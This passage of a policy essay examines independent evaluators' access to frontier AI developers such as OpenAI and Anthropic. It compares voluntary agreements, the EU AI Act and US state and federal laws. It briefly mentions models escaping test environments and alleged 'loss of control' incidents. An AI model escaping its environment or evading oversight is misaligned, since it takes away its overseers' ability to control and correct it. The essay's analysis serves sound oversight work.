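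Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of four assessors and expects their work to be valuable, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and that nobody there could explain why they had to negotiate after the pledge.

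Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

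The critics are right about the first phase. Altman promised access like an employee's, and an employee doesn't need permission to speak to a colleague. It's too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because the company describes these agreements as a beginning and plans further work with Transluce in early 2027. But if the next phase is no better, assessors who rely on a voluntary pledge can't do much about it.

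### How the terms compare with what researchers recommend

Charnock and colleagues published detailed recommendations for embedded evaluation in September, shortly before these negotiations produced results. Neither company's terms meet all of the recommendations, but Anthropic's terms for METR come closer.

| Recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Same access as staff doing similar work | Roughly, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff |
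| Continuous presence | Promised as ongoing | Four months |
| Detailed reports at least quarterly | METR publishes its own assessments; no reported schedule | Two reports |
| Evaluator controls the report; developer has narrow redaction rights | Yes | Largely, except for what staff say |
| Serious concerns can go to the board or a similar body | None reported | None reported |

Under the recommendation on access, an evaluator would receive anything it asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which the developer would have to share. Both sides would agree on these rights before the work began. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would make it harder for a developer to restrict access halfway through or prevent evaluators from following up a worrying result.

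They also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public was told that the assessment took place, when, and why. Some companies might take part only on those terms. The clause would allow developers to suppress evidence, but the public would at least know about each withdrawal, so outsiders could count withdrawals and ask about them.

The last row of the table may matter most in an emergency. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take a serious unresolved problem to the company's board or another oversight body and, if other measures fail, to a government. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. It argues that real control requires someone with the authority to stop a system, and that this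 power is unproven until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, METR's position at Anthropic greatly improves what outsiders can learn but gives them no control over what Anthropic does next.

### What European law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when that information isn't enough, or when the office is investigating serious risks from the most capable models. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation.

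Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue, so a company that feared a much longer delay to an important product might find it cheaper to pay. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the EU market, which would cost the company far more. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so nobody knows how readily it will use them.

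These powers belong to the Commission. A university or non-profit gains no right of access unless the Commission appoints it, and a developer can still close its account. The Act also only partly covers internal models. According to its preamble, a developer's duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether an AI agent that helps build the next product is essential to it.

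The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further on private evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. It must then explain to the AI Office why the exception applied.

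That explanation is the closest thing in any of these rules to a notice that outside testing didn't happen. But it goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must show compliance in some other way.

### What American law requires

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists the American laws and bills on outside evaluation as of October 2026. Of the enacted laws it lists, only Illinois' SB 315 requires developers of the most capable models to undergo outside audits. It became law in July, and the audits will be annual, beginning in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies.

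The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. This could reveal broken promises, and thezvi found that OpenAI's agreements lacked this kind of check. But an audit of compliance needn't include any new tests of a model. If a developer promised very little in its framework, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had kept its promises.

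California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its most serious risks. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The law doesn't require them to let outsiders test a model, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

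SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to government officials or to the right people inside the company. It doesn't give them the same protection for telling a private evaluator. An OpenAI employee who speaks to Apollo without approval could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who goes to the state's attorney general.

In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, which regulate evaluators and auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, bodies it considers expert and independent enough to assess AI systems. No developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may help customers tell a serious evaluator from a poor one, but they don't help any evaluator gain access to a developer's systems.

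The federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would go much further by requiring the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. As of October 2026, Congress hadn't passed it. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposed assessments twice a year, but would override some state laws on AI. If passed in its current form, the draft might weaken state protections before there was evidence that the federal system worked.

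The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September, is weaker than any of these laws. No court can enforce the one-page document, which Trump has called "morally binding". It lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't explain who should do the evaluations or how.

A state that sues a company can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents, which no evaluator working under contract can do. California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit comes only after something has gone wrong, and much of the evidence may remain confidential.

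### The case against compulsory access

The best argument against requiring access by law is that the tests aren't ready. If the law requires a certificate before anyone knows how to measure the risk, companies will get certificates that mean very little. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the weaker tests missed 20 flawed ones, and a compulsory scheme based on those tests would certify all 20.

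Legal benefits could make this worse. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, a company whose system passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The Great American AI Act would protect assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If rules like these were combined, a company could use a favourable assessment to defend itself against an injured customer, who couldn't sue the assessor for careless work.

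Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies, and they cite research warning of a "monoculture" in which both groups share the same ideas about risk. How serious the shortage is depends on what the law would cover. If it applied to ten developers, and each needed a team of six for four months twice a year, the work would require 40 full-time evaluators. If it also covered 10,000 organisations that use AI in important decisions, and each needed three months of one evaluator's time a year, it would require another 2,500.

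A law limited to the largest developers therefore looks manageable. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so at least some evaluators can grow without charging the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation should also cover the everyday harms of AI in workplaces and public services, a broader system that would take much longer to staff. Their argument is a good reason to train more evaluators, but a weaker reason to delay a law for the largest developers until enough evaluators are ready.

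Legal requirements could also encourage companies to provide only what the law lists and to have lawyers check every answer. AI developers have already been more reluctant to open up to the EU's AI Office than to Britain's institute, which has no regulatory powers. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond what a legislature would have required, and a badly designed law might make such arrangements rarer.

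Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some support for starting with voluntary measures. They examined fifty older ways of checking people in power and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision, for example, began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. But people remember the checks that survived, so such a list will tend to leave out voluntary schemes that faded away. It therefore can't show how often a voluntary start leads to a lasting rule.

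### How the law could require access without a pass mark

Most of these objections apply to compulsory certificates more than to compulsory access. A law can require a developer to let qualified evaluators in without requiring the evaluators to declare the model safe. If the methods are poor, the evaluators can report that the evidence is insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

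Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for settling disputes over access. The evaluator would first write down what it wanted to find out and what information it needed. An oversight body would then check that the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the evaluator examine a file in a secure room, and an arbitrator would make the final decision. An evaluator that mishandled trade secrets could lose its right to work. Two of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from more demand for evaluation, but a neutral arbitrator would also protect developers from unreasonable requests.

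The idea of requiring access by law comes partly from the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms. A platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the request, and a regulator decides. This is the closest existing model for a right that private researchers hold and a company can't cancel at will.

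Enforcing such rights can be slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An AI developer could release and retire several models in that time. An evaluator who lost access in the middle of a test would need a temporary order restoring it within days, before the full case is heard.

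The objection about lost goodwill is harder to answer. Legislators could set a legal minimum and leave companies free to offer more, as Anthropic has done. They could also limit the requirement to a few companies, because voluntary terms don't bind a developer that refuses to take part. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may also be more willing to commission a one-off assessment when they expect a good result. A law that fixed the schedule would stop developers from choosing when to be assessed, even if it let them and the assessors agree on the details of each visit.

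The value of legally required access also depends on what the government can do after a bad finding. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. With today's methods, an evaluator may be able to show that a model escapes from its test environment, but proving that this will soon cause a disaster is much harder. Under such a bill, guaranteed access would give the public more evidence but rarely lead the government to act.

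### What each instrument still allows

The table shows what a developer could still do under each set of terms or rules. The entries for the voluntary agreements are based on the terms that the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Instrument and status | Relocate? | Revoke? | Remove? | Must it give notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for METR: voluntary, since October 2026 | Harder, because METR can use internal systems | Apparently yes | Yes, though Anthropic has separately promised to keep most weights | None reported |
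| OpenAI's four agreements: voluntary, since November 2026 | Yes, by using a model outside the agreed scope | Apparently yes | Yes | None reported |
| White House Accord: signed September 2026, not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act: in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, into purely internal use or out of the EU market | Not from the Commission or its experts; yes from others | Weights yes; required documents no | No general duty |
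| EU code of practice: voluntary | As under the AI Act | Yes, if required outside tests still take place | As under the AI Act | Must tell the AI Office why no outsider tested a model |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yes, but the yearly audit continues | Can change auditors, but can't skip the audit | Probably yes | Not under the audit rule |
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Yes, but must report risks from internal use to the state | Yes | Yes | Must state outsiders' role when it releases a model |
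| California SB 813 and AB 1405: enacted September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act: a bill | Probably, but assessments would continue | Could not go without a licensed assessor | Probably yes | Depends on the final text |

A developer that excluded the Commission's experts would risk a large fine, and from 2028 a developer that skipped an Illinois audit would break the law. In most other cases, developers can still withdraw a system from an evaluator they no longer want. None of these instruments clearly requires a developer to tell the public that it has ended an evaluator's access.

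A law could require developers to disclose when they withdraw a system from outside testing, without settling the harder arguments about compulsory testing. The developer would publish the date, the evaluator's name and a general reason, and give a regulator any details too sensitive to make public. In an emergency, the developer could cut off access first and report afterwards. The rule wouldn't depend on mature testing methods or a large supply of evaluators, and complying would take very little time.

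A developer could still avoid the rule by never giving an evaluator access, or by agreeing to a six-week assessment and not renewing it. To close that gap, it would also have to publish a list of its current outside assessments and their end dates.
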